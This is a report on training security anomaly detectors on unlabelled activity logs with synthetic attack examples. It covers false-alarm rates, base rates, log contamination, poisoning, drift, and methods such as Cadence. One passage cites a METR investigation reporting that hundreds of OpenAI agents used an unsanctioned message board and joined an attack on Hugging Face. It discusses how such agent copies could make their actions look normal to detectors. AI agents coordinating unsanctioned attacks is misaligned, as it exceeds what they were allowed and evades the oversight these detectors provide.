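# Training anomaly detectors on benign activity logs with synthetic positives, and the effect of noisy or poisoned logs

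## Activity logs, anomaly detectors and the cost of false alarms

In computer security, an anomaly detector is a program that searches an organisation's activity logs for entries that look out of place. Organisations have plenty of these logs but few records of actual attacks, so some security teams train their detectors on ordinary activity alone. They treat past logs as benign, generate attack-like examples from them, and train a classifier to tell the real entries from the generated ones. Whether this works depends partly on how clean the logs were and partly on whether the detector raises few enough false alarms, which is much harder to achieve than it first appears.

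### What a log records

The US standards agency NIST defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks". Each entry records one event, in which a user or account does something to a resource at a given time. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026), organisations should record the date and time of each event, the user or process, the file name, a description and the equipment involved, and should keep their logs searchable for at least 12 months.

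When an employee opens a file in Google Drive, the log entry contains the employee's email address, the type of event (such as View or Download), the time, the document's ID and owner, and usually an IP address, according to Google's *Drive log events*. The entries don't always match what the employee did. Drive can log a PDF preview as a Download, and it logs no Print event when someone prints an open Google Docs file.

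A database query leaves a similar trace. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to audit logs in BigQuery*, the logs of BigQuery, a service for querying large tables, help users answer "Who did what, where, and when?" An entry gives the time, operation and resource, and it can include the query text and table names.

Windows records a successful login as event 4624. The sample entry in Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on* shows an Administrator account, the time to a fraction of a second, the workstation, the source address and a code for the kind of login. The code is 2 for a login at the machine itself, 3 for a connection over the network and 10 for a remote desktop session.

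None of these entries records whether the person had a good reason. An engineer who downloads a design document for work leaves the same log entry as one who downloads it to sell it.

### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A security team can write rules that describe known attacks and raise an alarm whenever an event matches one. Microsoft, for instance, recommends watching the login log for disabled or guest accounts that nobody should be using. Such rules work very well for the behaviour they describe. But attackers' methods, a company's internal systems and its access controls all keep changing. In *Facade*, the paper on Google's system for catching malicious insiders, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) consider it close to impossible to keep rules up to date for everything an attacker might touch.

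To build a supervised classifier, the team collects past events and labels each one as attack or benign. A learning algorithm then finds the patterns that separate the two, so the team doesn't have to write rules.

An anomaly detector learns a model of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it, so it can be trained without examples of attacks. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as the points x where p(x) ≤ τ, where p(x) is the probability density of normal data and τ is a small threshold. Often the density has to depend on circumstances. For example, opening a payroll file is normal for a payroll clerk but unusual for a chip designer.

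In principle, such a detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it has two weaknesses. Its training data must be normal, or nearly so, and nobody has fully checked that it is. Most unusual activity is also innocent. For example, most of what an employee does in the first week after changing teams will be unusual.

Labelled attacks are hard to collect. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a security company's attempt to gather labels for abuse of its own platform. The team used confirmed alerts from existing rules, tickets from threat hunts, staged attacks on internal accounts and manual investigations, but genuine abuse was still so rare in the resulting data that they preferred methods that learn without labels. *DeepWeave* (2026), on detecting intrusions in network traffic, notes that representative labels are expensive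 to obtain for each family of attack, while benign traffic may be abundant.

Even a good collection of old attacks may be a poor guide to the next one. Kantchelian and colleagues expect the next insider to differ from earlier ones in targets, strategy and goals. *Jev-IDS* (2026) gives some idea of how such a change affects detection. It compares detectors on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark of network connections whose test data include attack types missing from the training data. A Random Forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, learned from all the labelled attacks. It caught 76.4% of the test attacks of known types and 26.3% of those of new types. An Isolation Forest, which learns only from benign connections and scores each connection by how easily random splits separate it from the rest, caught 64.3% and 57.3% respectively. The reported precision implies that both raised false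 alarms on a little over 2% of the benign connections, so the comparison is reasonably fair at that setting. The exact figures will not carry over to a modern company, because the traffic is badly out of date and only 300 of the test attacks were of new types. Still, the Random Forest's detection rate was about two-thirds lower on new types than on known ones, while the Isolation Forest's was about a tenth lower.

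*Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) finds a related drop on the same benchmark. Its models were substantially more accurate when every attack type in the test also occurred in training, and their accuracy fell to between 0.77 and 0.80 on the official test set, which includes new types. The paper attributes the gap to novelty alone. This seems too strong, because models can apparently do as badly on attack types that are rare in the training data as on those that are absent from it. Recall was zero on the 1,231 test examples of a password-guessing attack that occurred 53 times in the training data.

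Old attacks still have some value as training data. *DUPIN* (2026), which presents a supervised tool for reconstructing attacks after the fact, acknowledges that the tool can detect only attack types already observed, but argues that different campaigns often go through the same basic steps. By that reasoning, a model trained on break-ins has a fair chance of detecting the next break-in but a poor chance of detecting sabotage.

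### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors give each event a numerical score, which is higher the more anomalous the event looks. The security team picks a threshold, and events that score above it raise an alarm. An attack event that raises an alarm is a true positive (TP), and one that doesn't is a false negative (FN). A benign event that raises an alarm is a false positive (FP), and one that doesn't is a true negative (TN).

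Throughout this report, "positive" means anomalous. Some papers use the opposite convention. Ruff and colleagues mark the distribution of normal data with a plus sign, and in research on recommendation systems, positive examples are genuine user-item pairs.

Three ratios come out of the four counts, with formulas as in *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate intrusion detection in industrial plants:

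- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attack events that raise an alarm;
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign events that raise an alarm;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. The false-positive rate is the fraction of benign events, which number in the millions, that trigger an alarm. Precision is the fraction of alarms shown to an analyst that are correct.

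Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at each threshold. Which threshold a team should choose depends on its audit budget, the number or share of events or users that its analysts can examine. If they always examine the highest-scoring events, the budget determines the threshold. Since nearly all events are benign, the share of events they examine nearly equals the false-positive rate, and Kantchelian and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable.

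### Ten million events a day

Suppose a large company logs 10 million events a day, and its detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. Kantchelian and colleagues, who use the same figures, call this volume unmanageable for a security team of typical size. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the company would need about a hundred analysts working on false alarms full-time.

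If the day also includes 10 real attack events and the detector catches all of them, analysts face 10,010 alarms. Precision is 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%, so an analyst would go through about a thousand alarms, on average, for each real one.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Write b for the base rate (the share of all events that belong to attacks), r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then

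precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

In the example, b is one in a million. With perfect recall, precision reaches one half only when f falls to about b, or one false alarm per million benign events. The table shows how precision changes as f falls, both when the detector catches all 10 attack events and when it catches only 5.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision, 10 caught | Precision, 5 caught |
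|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 50% | 33% |

Missing half the attack events reduces precision by at most half. Over most of the table, a tenfold change in the false-positive rate changes precision almost tenfold.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculated how false alarms affect precision at a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision was 66% at perfect recall and 58% at 70% recall. At 100 false alarms a day, precision fell to about 2%, and Axelsson thought nobody would care when the alarm went off. This prediction has less support than the calculations, because Axelsson found no experiments on how security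 staff respond to false alarms and relied instead on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. Those operators seemed to lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of what a "low" false-alarm rate is. High precision is possible in practice, as *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports 80.1% precision over 1,088 alerts that customers graded. But that system investigates security incidents, where attacks are presumably far more common than in a raw log, and precision doesn't measure how many attacks it missed. Its precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, partly because early signs of a break-in can look like an innocent but unusual login.

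### The low end of the ROC curve

For a log of this size, the only usable part of the ROC curve is the far left, at false-positive rates of perhaps 1 in 100,000 and below. Recall may be poor there, but that matters less because an attack usually leaves several events behind, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that catching one of them is enough to start an investigation that can find the others.

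Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack event scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, nearly all of which would produce more false alarms than any company could handle. Recall at false-positive rates below 0.01% can change the area by at most 0.0001.

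Two hypothetical detectors are run on the ten-million-event log. The first catches 99% of attack events at a false-positive rate of 1% but none at rates below 0.1%, and its area under the ROC curve is about 0.99. The second catches 3 of the 10 attack events at a false-positive rate of one in a million but does no better than chance on the rest at higher rates, so its area is 0.65. Analysts with time for 13 alarms a day would find three attack events with the second detector and none with the first.

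*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) uses artificial data, with one attack for every hundred benign events, to show that a ROC curve can look excellent even when about half the alarms are false. The detector reaches 99% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects. The paper also reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences and finds that more than half used unsuitable performance measures at least in part. It recommends reporting precision and recall, and computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate that analysts could handle. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) uses the area under the precision-recall curve as its main measure.

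Precision can also mislead if attacks are far more common in the test data than in real life. The Isolation Forest in *Jev-IDS* had a precision of 97.4% in a test where 1,126 of the 2,000 connections were attacks. With the same recall and false-positive rate on the ten-million-event log, it would catch about six of the ten attack events and raise more than 200,000 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 0.003%. The test also had too few benign connections to show that a detector was much better. One false alarm among its 874 benign connections gives a false-positive rate of 0.11%, and measuring a rate of one in a million takes millions of benign events.

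## The assumption that past activity was benign

A security team that trains a detector on its own logs labels millions or billions of past events as normal without checking them. Kantchelian and colleagues justify this by assuming that the overwhelming majority of events at Google are benign, and they conclude from their experiments that the assumption is critical. But a low share of bad events isn't enough on its own. For the detector to find attacks, four things have to be true, at least roughly:

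- nearly all the events in the logs are legitimate;
- no single kind of attack is common in the logs;
- the logs cover the normal behaviour that will occur later;
- attacks look unusual given who performs them.

The oldest of these assumptions is that attacks look unusual. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed in 1987 that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage", and most later anomaly detectors depend on this idea. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) list nine assumptions behind such detectors, including Denning's, and dispute each one. They were writing about network traffic, and not all of their objections apply to logs of who opened which file.

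### An insider whom nobody has caught

Workplace frauds in a 2026 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners lasted a median of 12 months, and 5% lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Facade trains on one year of logs, so a fraudulent insider could easily be active for that whole year. These figures are only a rough guide because they exclude undiscovered frauds and because fraud differs from data theft.

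A data theft at Google went undetected for about 19 months. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the software engineer Linwei Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022, and had uploaded more than 500 by May 2, 2023. Google logged its employees' network activity, including file transfers, but found these uploads only around December 29, 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions and upheld the others, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

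Anyone training a detector on Google's transfer logs in the almost eight months after the last of those uploads would have labelled the uploads normal. The uploads would have been contamination, meaning training events that are labelled normal but are not, whatever the cause.

Still, Facade's training set has about 10 billion events after Google merges repeated ones, so 500 thefts would be one event in 20 million. Nearly all events would be legitimate even with a thousand more cases like Ding's.

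The assumption that past activity was benign is much weaker for traffic that arrives from the open internet. Gates and Taylor cite an arbitrarily chosen day on which 138 outside machines scanned the network of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, making about 8 million connection attempts. That was more than double the number of successful incoming connections. A detector trained on that day's attempts would learn that scanning is normal. Logs of document access are presumably cleaner, because only people with working accounts can add to them.

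Whether activity is legitimate also depends on local rules. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site may forbid and a university may consider ordinary. The same log could therefore be nearly clean by the university's rules and badly contaminated by the military site's.

### Many copies of the same attack

Suppose a log of 10 billion events contains 10,000 malicious ones, or one in a million. If they are divided evenly among a thousand different kinds, there are ten of each. If they are all engineers downloading payroll tables, the share of malicious events is the same, but the detector may learn to treat these downloads as normal.

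The classifier trains on natural events from the logs, labelled "normal", and synthetic positives, labelled "anomalous". If the logs contain N natural events of some kind and the training data include S synthetic positives that look like them, a share N / (N + S) of the examples of that kind is labelled "normal". Suppose the training data include 1,000 synthetic positives that look like an engineer downloading a payroll table. If the logs contain ten real thefts of this kind, about 1% of these examples are labelled normal, and the classifier should still learn that such downloads are anomalous. With 10,000 thefts, the share is 91%, and the classifier will probably learn that they are normal.

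Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) assume something close to this premise in *Casting out Demons*, their work on network traffic. They accept that the total volume of attacks in a log may be high, but expect each specific attack to be rare compared with legitimate traffic. They note that this can fail during a denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with requests, or during the outbreak of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. While a worm such as Slammer is spreading, many infected machines do the same thing at once.

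Cretu and colleagues expect a long training period to help, because defenders eventually patch or disconnect the machines infected by a worm, and the worm's events become a smaller part of the log. Suppose a worm adds 10 million events a day for two days at a company that otherwise logs 10 million a day. It makes up half of a log that covers only those two days, but about 0.5% of a log that covers the year. This is a large improvement, but the worm's 20 million nearly identical events remain in the log and may well be enough to make it look normal. Cretu and colleagues also point out that a longer log is more likely to contain at least one attack.

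AI agents could make the assumption that past activity was benign false, because an organisation can run thousands of copies of one agent, and the copies tend to behave alike. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR did not study log detectors, so applying its findings to them is an inference. If several hundred agents take the same unsanctioned action while a company is collecting its training logs, the action will appear hundreds of times, under many accounts, labelled "normal".

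When several accounts do similar things, the cause is usually benign. Facade drops a high-scoring event if enough other people with similar coworkers did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this safe as long as compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption seems poor for copies of one AI agent, because whatever makes one copy misbehave may affect the others too. Facade doesn't cover AI agents, and it describes users by their meetings, code reviews and managers, which agents mostly lack.

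### A reorganisation

Suppose a company moves 200 engineers from its phone division to its data centres. Within a week they open thousands of documents that none of them had opened during the period covered by the training logs. A detector that had learned a separate profile for each engineer would raise many false alarms.

Facade avoids much of this problem because it represents each user by a description of their job and coworkers, updated daily, rather than by their identity. It learns which resources people with such coworkers tend to open. Once an engineer's description reflects the new team, the new team's documents should look normal. Kantchelian and colleagues compared models whose training data ended between 0 and 365 days before a simulated attack. At false-positive rates below 1 in 10,000, the oldest model did about as well as the newest, despite many reorganisations at Google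 in between. The test covers one company and one exercise with 15 volunteers, but it is good evidence that ordinary reorganisations don't have to ruin a detector of this design.

Other changes could be worse. Change in normal behaviour over time is called drift, and *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) divides it into data drift, where people keep doing the same things but at different frequencies, and concept drift, where the behaviours themselves change. Moving the engineers is closer to data drift, since they still open the files that their teammates open. If the company instead gave all staff access to every design document, reading another team's designs would become ordinary, and updating the descriptions of the users wouldn't correct what the model had learned.

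Concept drift can occur even when the logs look the same. If a company forbids contractors to open customer records and some continue to do so, their log entries won't change, and a model trained before the ban will still classify them as normal.

The obvious remedy is to retrain on recent logs. Gates and Taylor complain that researchers usually neglect retraining, although Denning had already proposed giving recent behaviour more weight. However, investigators have had the least time to find attacks in recent logs. A team training on Google's transfer logs in June 2023 would have included all of Ding's uploads from the previous year, but could have removed them by January 2024. If year-old models work nearly as well as new ones, a company may be better off training on older logs and removing any attacks discovered since.

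### Theft of files that belong to the job

Ding's case is a harder test of the premise that attacks look unusual. According to the indictment, Google restricted the stolen material to employees whose duties related to it. Ding had permission to read the files, and he wrote software for the data centres they described.

When Ding opened a design document to steal it, the event could have had the same action and context as when a colleague opened it to fix a bug. A detector that uses only these features must give both events the same score, so no threshold can catch the theft without also flagging the colleague. Kantchelian and colleagues call this Facade's main limitation. They consider the system unsuitable for catching employees who take sensitive files relevant to their own work, and Google relies on other defences for that.

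Cleaner logs wouldn't help here. This kind of theft also does little damage when it contaminates the training logs, because it trains the detector to accept events it would have accepted anyway.

Other steps in the same theft may still look unusual. Few engineers have a work reason to copy confidential designs to a personal account, and when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, Google detected it within six days. Whether an attack looks unusual therefore depends partly on which events the team gives the detector and how the team describes them. Facade ignores whether a user viewed, ran or shared a resource, which makes it easier to apply to many kinds of log but discards some differences that could make an attack look unusual.

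### Noise, poisoning and drift

Kantchelian and colleagues expect any large system's logs to be contaminated by human and software errors, such as configuration mistakes, as well as by attacks. Random noise is contamination unrelated to any particular attack. For example, when two nurses share a workstation, the log may attribute one nurse's activity to the other. Random noise can be unevenly spread, since a faulty configuration can produce the same wrong entry thousands of times.

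Poisoning is contamination of the logs by real attack activity. Past thieves may have left it there by accident, or an attacker may have planted it to make later attacks look normal. Some people reserve the word for deliberate contamination, but the same records have the same effect on a classifier whether or not they were planted, and Cretu and colleagues also use the word for any attack that ends up in the training data.

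Equal amounts of noise and poisoning can do very different damage. Ten thousand events attributed to the wrong users will usually be spread over many kinds of activity, with only a few of each, whereas ten thousand similar thefts are all the kind of event the detector is supposed to catch.

Drift differs from contamination in that the labels were right at the time of collection. If an engineer has since changed teams, their visits to the old team's files last year were normal, even if the same visits would be suspicious now. Removing the bad events can deal with contamination, but dealing with drift requires newer data or better descriptions of users.

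It can be hard to tell a change in normal activity from an attack, a problem that *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls "drift-anomaly ambiguity". If 30 employees open an unfamiliar folder in the same week, they may have joined a new project, or somebody may have stolen their passwords. Adding that week to the training data as normal would be correct if they had joined a new project, but would poison the model if their passwords had been stolen.

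### Whether to train on known attacks instead

A team that used records of real attacks as its positive examples would still have to assume that past activity was benign, because a classifier also needs examples of normal activity, and those would generally come from the same unchecked logs. Using real attacks instead of synthetic ones would mainly affect what the classifier learns about attacks.

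Kantchelian and colleagues argue that synthetic positives are the better choice even when a team has records of past attacks. They expect those attacks to be too few and too alike to teach a model about new ones. They postulate this without testing it. The comparison in *Jev-IDS* gives it some support, since the classifier trained on labelled attacks did far worse on new types of attack.

In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to expect such failures. A classifier trained on normal data and known anomalies in effect compares two densities, h₁(x) for normal data and h₂(x) for the anomalies, and calls x normal when h₁(x)/h₂(x) is above some threshold. If x is rare in normal data but even rarer among the known anomalies, the ratio is large and x passes as normal. In their example, a model trained on healthy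 patients and patients with high blood pressure may classify somebody with abnormally low blood pressure as healthy. Similarly, if all of a company's past thieves took source code, its classifier may label an engineer reading payroll tables as normal.

But Lau and colleagues still use known anomalies. They train on known and synthetic anomalies together, which beat training on the known ones alone for 19 of 24 categories of anomaly that were missing from the training data. This is good evidence for adding synthetic examples to known ones. A team using Facade would want to know whether known attacks improve a detector that already has synthetic examples, and the result is weaker evidence for that. On that question, Lau and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods given even 1% labelled anomalies outperformed methods given none. Their own tests used network connections, medical records,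 images and text, not a company's access logs.

The two positions are compatible, because known attacks may make poor training data by themselves and still be a useful supplement. At Facade's scale, however, they would need extra weight. Facade draws ten synthetic positives for each natural event, or about 100 billion for a year of logs. A thousand known attack events would be one in 100 million of the positive examples, and would hardly affect training unless the team weighted them more heavily, as Lau and colleagues do. A company with so few real attacks might also prefer to save them for testing, because a detector's high recall on attacks it was trained on is weak evidence that it will catch new ones.

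## How synthetic positives are made

To train a classifier without records of attacks, a team has to create events for it to treat as anomalous. The simplest method is to fill in every field at random. Other methods make more realistic events by changing one field of a real event, or by combining one employee's context with another employee's action. Realistic examples are usually more useful, because a classifier that has only learned to reject nonsensical events may not flag an engineer opening a payroll table. But the more realistic a synthetic positive is, the more likely it is to be a legitimate event.

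### Random points

Suppose a team wants to detect downloads at unusual hours, and its log contains 1,000 downloads. Of these, 960 are spread evenly across an eight-hour working day, or 120 an hour, and 40 across the other 16 hours, or 2.5 an hour. The team adds 240 synthetic downloads at random times, an average of 10 an hour, and trains a classifier to tell natural downloads from synthetic ones. During working hours, 120 of every 130 downloads are natural, so the classifier learns to treat downloads at those times as normal. Outside working hours, only 2.5 of every 12.5 are natural, so it learns to treat those downloads as anomalous.

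Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved that this works in general. Let s be the share of training examples that are natural, and let h(x) be how common natural events are at the point x, relative to the distribution that the synthetic ones come from. The probability that an example at x is natural is then

P(natural | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

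This is more than one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s, so the best possible classifier marks those points as normal and all others as anomalous. In the example, the threshold (1 − s)/s is 240/1,000 = 0.24, while h is 2.88 in working hours and 0.06 at night. Steinwart and colleagues also show that as a classifier's error rate approaches the lowest achievable one, the region it marks as normal approaches the correct one.

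The number of synthetic positives sets the threshold. If the team added only 24, one an hour, 71% of night-time downloads in the training data would be natural, and the classifier would classify them as normal. The number matters less if the team uses the classifier's score instead of its binary classification. The probability in the formula rises with h(x) for any value of s, so a perfect classifier would rank events in the same order with 24 synthetic positives as with 240.

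The distribution of the synthetic positives matters more, because it helps define what counts as an anomaly. A uniform distribution treats attacks as equally likely at every hour. Steinwart and colleagues consider this reasonable when a team knows nothing else, but note that other choices are sometimes better.

Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, used uniform draws to find faults in climate-control devices. Each device regularly reports several numbers, such as the room temperature and the thermostat setting. For each one, Sipple takes the lowest and highest reported values, widens the range slightly and draws a random value from it, independently of the others. If temperatures and settings both range from 15 to 30 degrees, one draw might combine a setting of 18 with a room at 28. Each value is ordinary by itself, but together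 they suggest a fault, which the classifier can learn to recognize.

On readings from 15 devices, Sipple's random forest had an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 and the neural network 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the best of four other detectors. On a dataset about forest cover, however, the two classifiers reached 0.80 and 0.86, while an extended version of Isolation Forest reached 0.93. A pilot system using the neural network monitors more than 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings, and over 44% of the device anomalies it reports lead to a call for a technician. That rate is encouraging for maintenance, but it may not carry over to detecting malicious insiders, who are presumably far rarer than broken dampers and sensors.

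Sipple's best settings used 30 to 60 synthetic positives for each natural example, depending on the dataset. A security team would struggle to tune this ratio the same way, because Sipple compared settings by the area under the ROC curve, which requires labelled anomalies. The area is also a poor measure of performance at very low false-positive rates.

Uniform draws become less useful as the number of features grows. Suppose each event has 20 numerical features, and normal events fill half the range of each one, independently of the others. A random draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of looking normal in every feature. Sipple counts this as an advantage, because hardly any synthetic positives will be mislabeled normal events. But the average draw is abnormal in ten features, whereas a careful attacker's event may be abnormal in only one. Out of a million draws, about 19 would be abnormal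 in exactly one feature, so the classifier would train on very few examples of the attacks that are hardest to detect.

Ruff and colleagues likewise warn that uniform draws quickly become ineffective in higher dimensions. In Sipple's tests on artificial data with up to 32 features, the method still beat the four alternatives. But the anomalies in those tests may have been random points, as they were in another of Sipple's artificial datasets, and this training makes random points the easiest anomalies to find.

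Uniform sampling has a further problem with activity logs, because most of their fields contain names instead of numbers. Suppose a company has 100 million documents, and most of the activity involves a few hundred thousand of them. Nearly every uniform draw would pick a document that hardly anybody opens. The classifier could then separate natural from synthetic events by learning which documents are popular, without learning anything about who opens them.

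### Changing one field of a real event

In *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2001) change a single field of a real event and keep the rest. For example, if a log shows a chip designer using a work laptop to open a chip diagram at 10 a.m., changing the resource might produce the same designer opening a payroll table on the same laptop at the same time. The user, laptop and time still fit together, so the classifier can flag the event only by learning what chip designers open. Fan and colleagues call such examples "near misses". They reason that because the boundary between normal and anomalous events is unknown, it is best to assume that it lies close to the normal ones.

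They also make extra synthetic positives around rare values. Learning algorithms prefer broad rules, and may lump a few unusual but normal events together with a much larger group. The resulting rule can be so broad that it covers attacks as well. To prevent this, the algorithm of Fan and colleagues goes through the fields one at a time:

1. Count how often each value of the field occurs, and note the count of the most common value.
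2. For each value v, subtract its count from the highest count, and pick that many natural events at random.
3. In each of these events, replace the field with a random value that is neither v nor the event's current value, and label the result anomalous.

For example, suppose a log contains 90 web connections, 8 email connections and 2 file transfers. The algorithm makes no synthetic positives for web, 90 − 8 = 82 for email and 90 − 2 = 88 for file transfers. On average, about 80 of these 170 will be fake email connections, 77 will be fake file transfers and 13 will be fake web connections. There are almost 40 fake file transfers for each real one, but only one fake web connection for about every seven real ones. Most of the fake file transfers have the other fields of a web connection, so the classifier has to learn in some detail what a real file transfer looks like.

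Changing a single field can easily produce a normal event by accident. If the algorithm changes the laptop's location from Zurich to Berlin, and the designer often works from Berlin, the classifier receives a legitimate event labelled "anomalous". To filter out such cases, Fan and colleagues trained a model on the natural events and the synthetic positives, removed every synthetic positive that the model classified as normal, and repeated the process. Three rounds of filtering made no significant difference to detection, so they concluded that most of their synthetic positives were truly anomalous. This is fairly weak evidence, because the filtering model had learned from the same labels it was supposed to check.

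For their main test without known attacks, they trained a program that learns classification rules on normal network connections and an equal number of synthetic positives. It then flagged 94.26% of the attack connections in the test data, but its performance varied enormously between types of attack:

| Type of attack | Share of connections flagged |
|---|---|
| Denial of service | 94.31% |
| Gaining access to an account from outside | 66.67% |
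| An ordinary user gaining full control of a machine | 47.06% |
| Probing a network for weaknesses | 1.34% |

The overall figure is almost the same as the one for denial of service, presumably because flooding a target produces a huge number of connections. Fan and colleagues regard probes as less dangerous than the other types of attack. But probes are often an attacker's first step, so a detector that misses nearly all of them loses a chance to give early warning.

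Fan and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of 2.02%, by which they mean the share of alarms that were false, so precision was about 98%. The false-positive rate, which is the share of benign connections that raised an alarm, depends on the mix of connections in the test. It would be about 2% if attacks and benign connections were equally common, and about 8% if there were four attack connections for each benign one.

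The test data are also a problem. They come from a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated a military base's network and attacked it. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, examined the laboratory's similar dataset from the following year. They built a detector so simple that it "could not possibly work". It checks one byte of each packet that opens a connection, and raises an alarm if that byte's value never appeared in training. Using one byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which would have rivalled the best systems in the original evaluation.

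When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the same detector caught none of the attacks. In the simulation, normal visitors came from a limited set of addresses, so a new address was a sign of an attack. A real public website gets visitors from new addresses all the time. Similar quirks of the simulation may well have inflated the results of Fan and colleagues' classifier, although it used different features and Mahoney and Chan didn't test the 1998 data. The 94.26% is therefore poor evidence of how the classifier would perform on a real network.

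### Redrawing a field by its frequency

If a program replaces a field with a value chosen uniformly, rare values will appear too often among the synthetic positives, and the classifier can again learn how common a value is instead of whether it fits its context. One remedy is to choose replacements in proportion to how often each value occurs in the log. If 5% of logins are to the mail server, about 5% of the replacements will be the mail server. The server alone then doesn't distinguish synthetic logins from real ones, so the classifier has to use who is logging in as well.

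Amin, Garg and Coskun, in *CADENCE* (2019), built a detector at Amazon on this idea. They use noise-contrastive estimation, a technique that estimates probabilities by training a classifier to tell real data from "noise" with a known distribution. Let p(a | c) be the probability of the value a in the context c, let q(a) be the frequency of a in the whole log, and suppose there are K synthetic positives for each natural event. For an ideal classifier,

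P(natural | a, c) = p(a | c) / (p(a | c) + K·q(a)).

Since the team knows K and q(a), it can work backwards from the classifier's output to p(a | c).

Suppose 1% of all logins at a company are to a server that builds software, and K is 10. Alice, a programmer, makes 40% of her logins to this server. For every 100 of her natural logins, the training data contain 40 natural logins to the build server and 1,000 × 1% = 10 synthetic ones, so the ideal output is 40/50, or 80%. Multiplying the odds of 4 to 1 by K·q(a) = 0.1 gives her true probability of 0.4. Bob, who works in sales, makes only one login in 10,000 to the server. His ideal output is about 0.1%, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.0001. Cadence scores an event by the negative logarithm of its probability, so a login to the build server gets a much higher anomaly score for Bob than for Alice.

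Real events have several fields, and there are too many possible combinations to estimate all their probabilities at once. Cadence therefore estimates probabilities one field at a time. For logins, it starts with the type of login given the user, then the source computer given the user and the type, and then the destination computer given all three. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole event. For each natural event, Amin and colleagues make ten synthetic positives per field by redrawing only that field. On one dataset, using more than ten made detection worse.

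In theory, noise-contrastive estimation eventually finds the right probabilities whatever the noise looks like. In practice, Amin and colleagues explain, noise that resembles the real data works better, because a classifier can distinguish unrealistic noise from real data without learning much. The estimates also get worse when the fields depend strongly on one another. Amin and colleagues used Cadence to find the least probable 1% of events in artificial data, and 57.7% of its picks were correct when the dependence was weak but only 12.8% when it was strong.

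Amin and colleagues then tested Cadence on logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where an authorised team had broken into accounts to test the laboratory's security. Cadence trained on eight days of logins and ranked the ninth day's, which included 261 by the team. They made three datasets, each with 1,000 sampled users plus every user whose account the team had used on the ninth day. Each test set had about a million logins, 0.02% to 0.03% of them attacks.

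Each result has two versions. One comes from the model after the last of 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. The other comes from the epoch with the largest area under the precision-recall curve, which can only be identified using the attack labels in the test data. The table shows how many attack logins were among the 100 and the 261 highest-scoring logins, averaged over two runs.

| Dataset | Top 100, final epoch | Top 100, best epoch | Top 261, final epoch | Top 261, best epoch |
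|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 35 | 87.5 | 98 |
| 2 | 27 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 111 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 48 | 50 |

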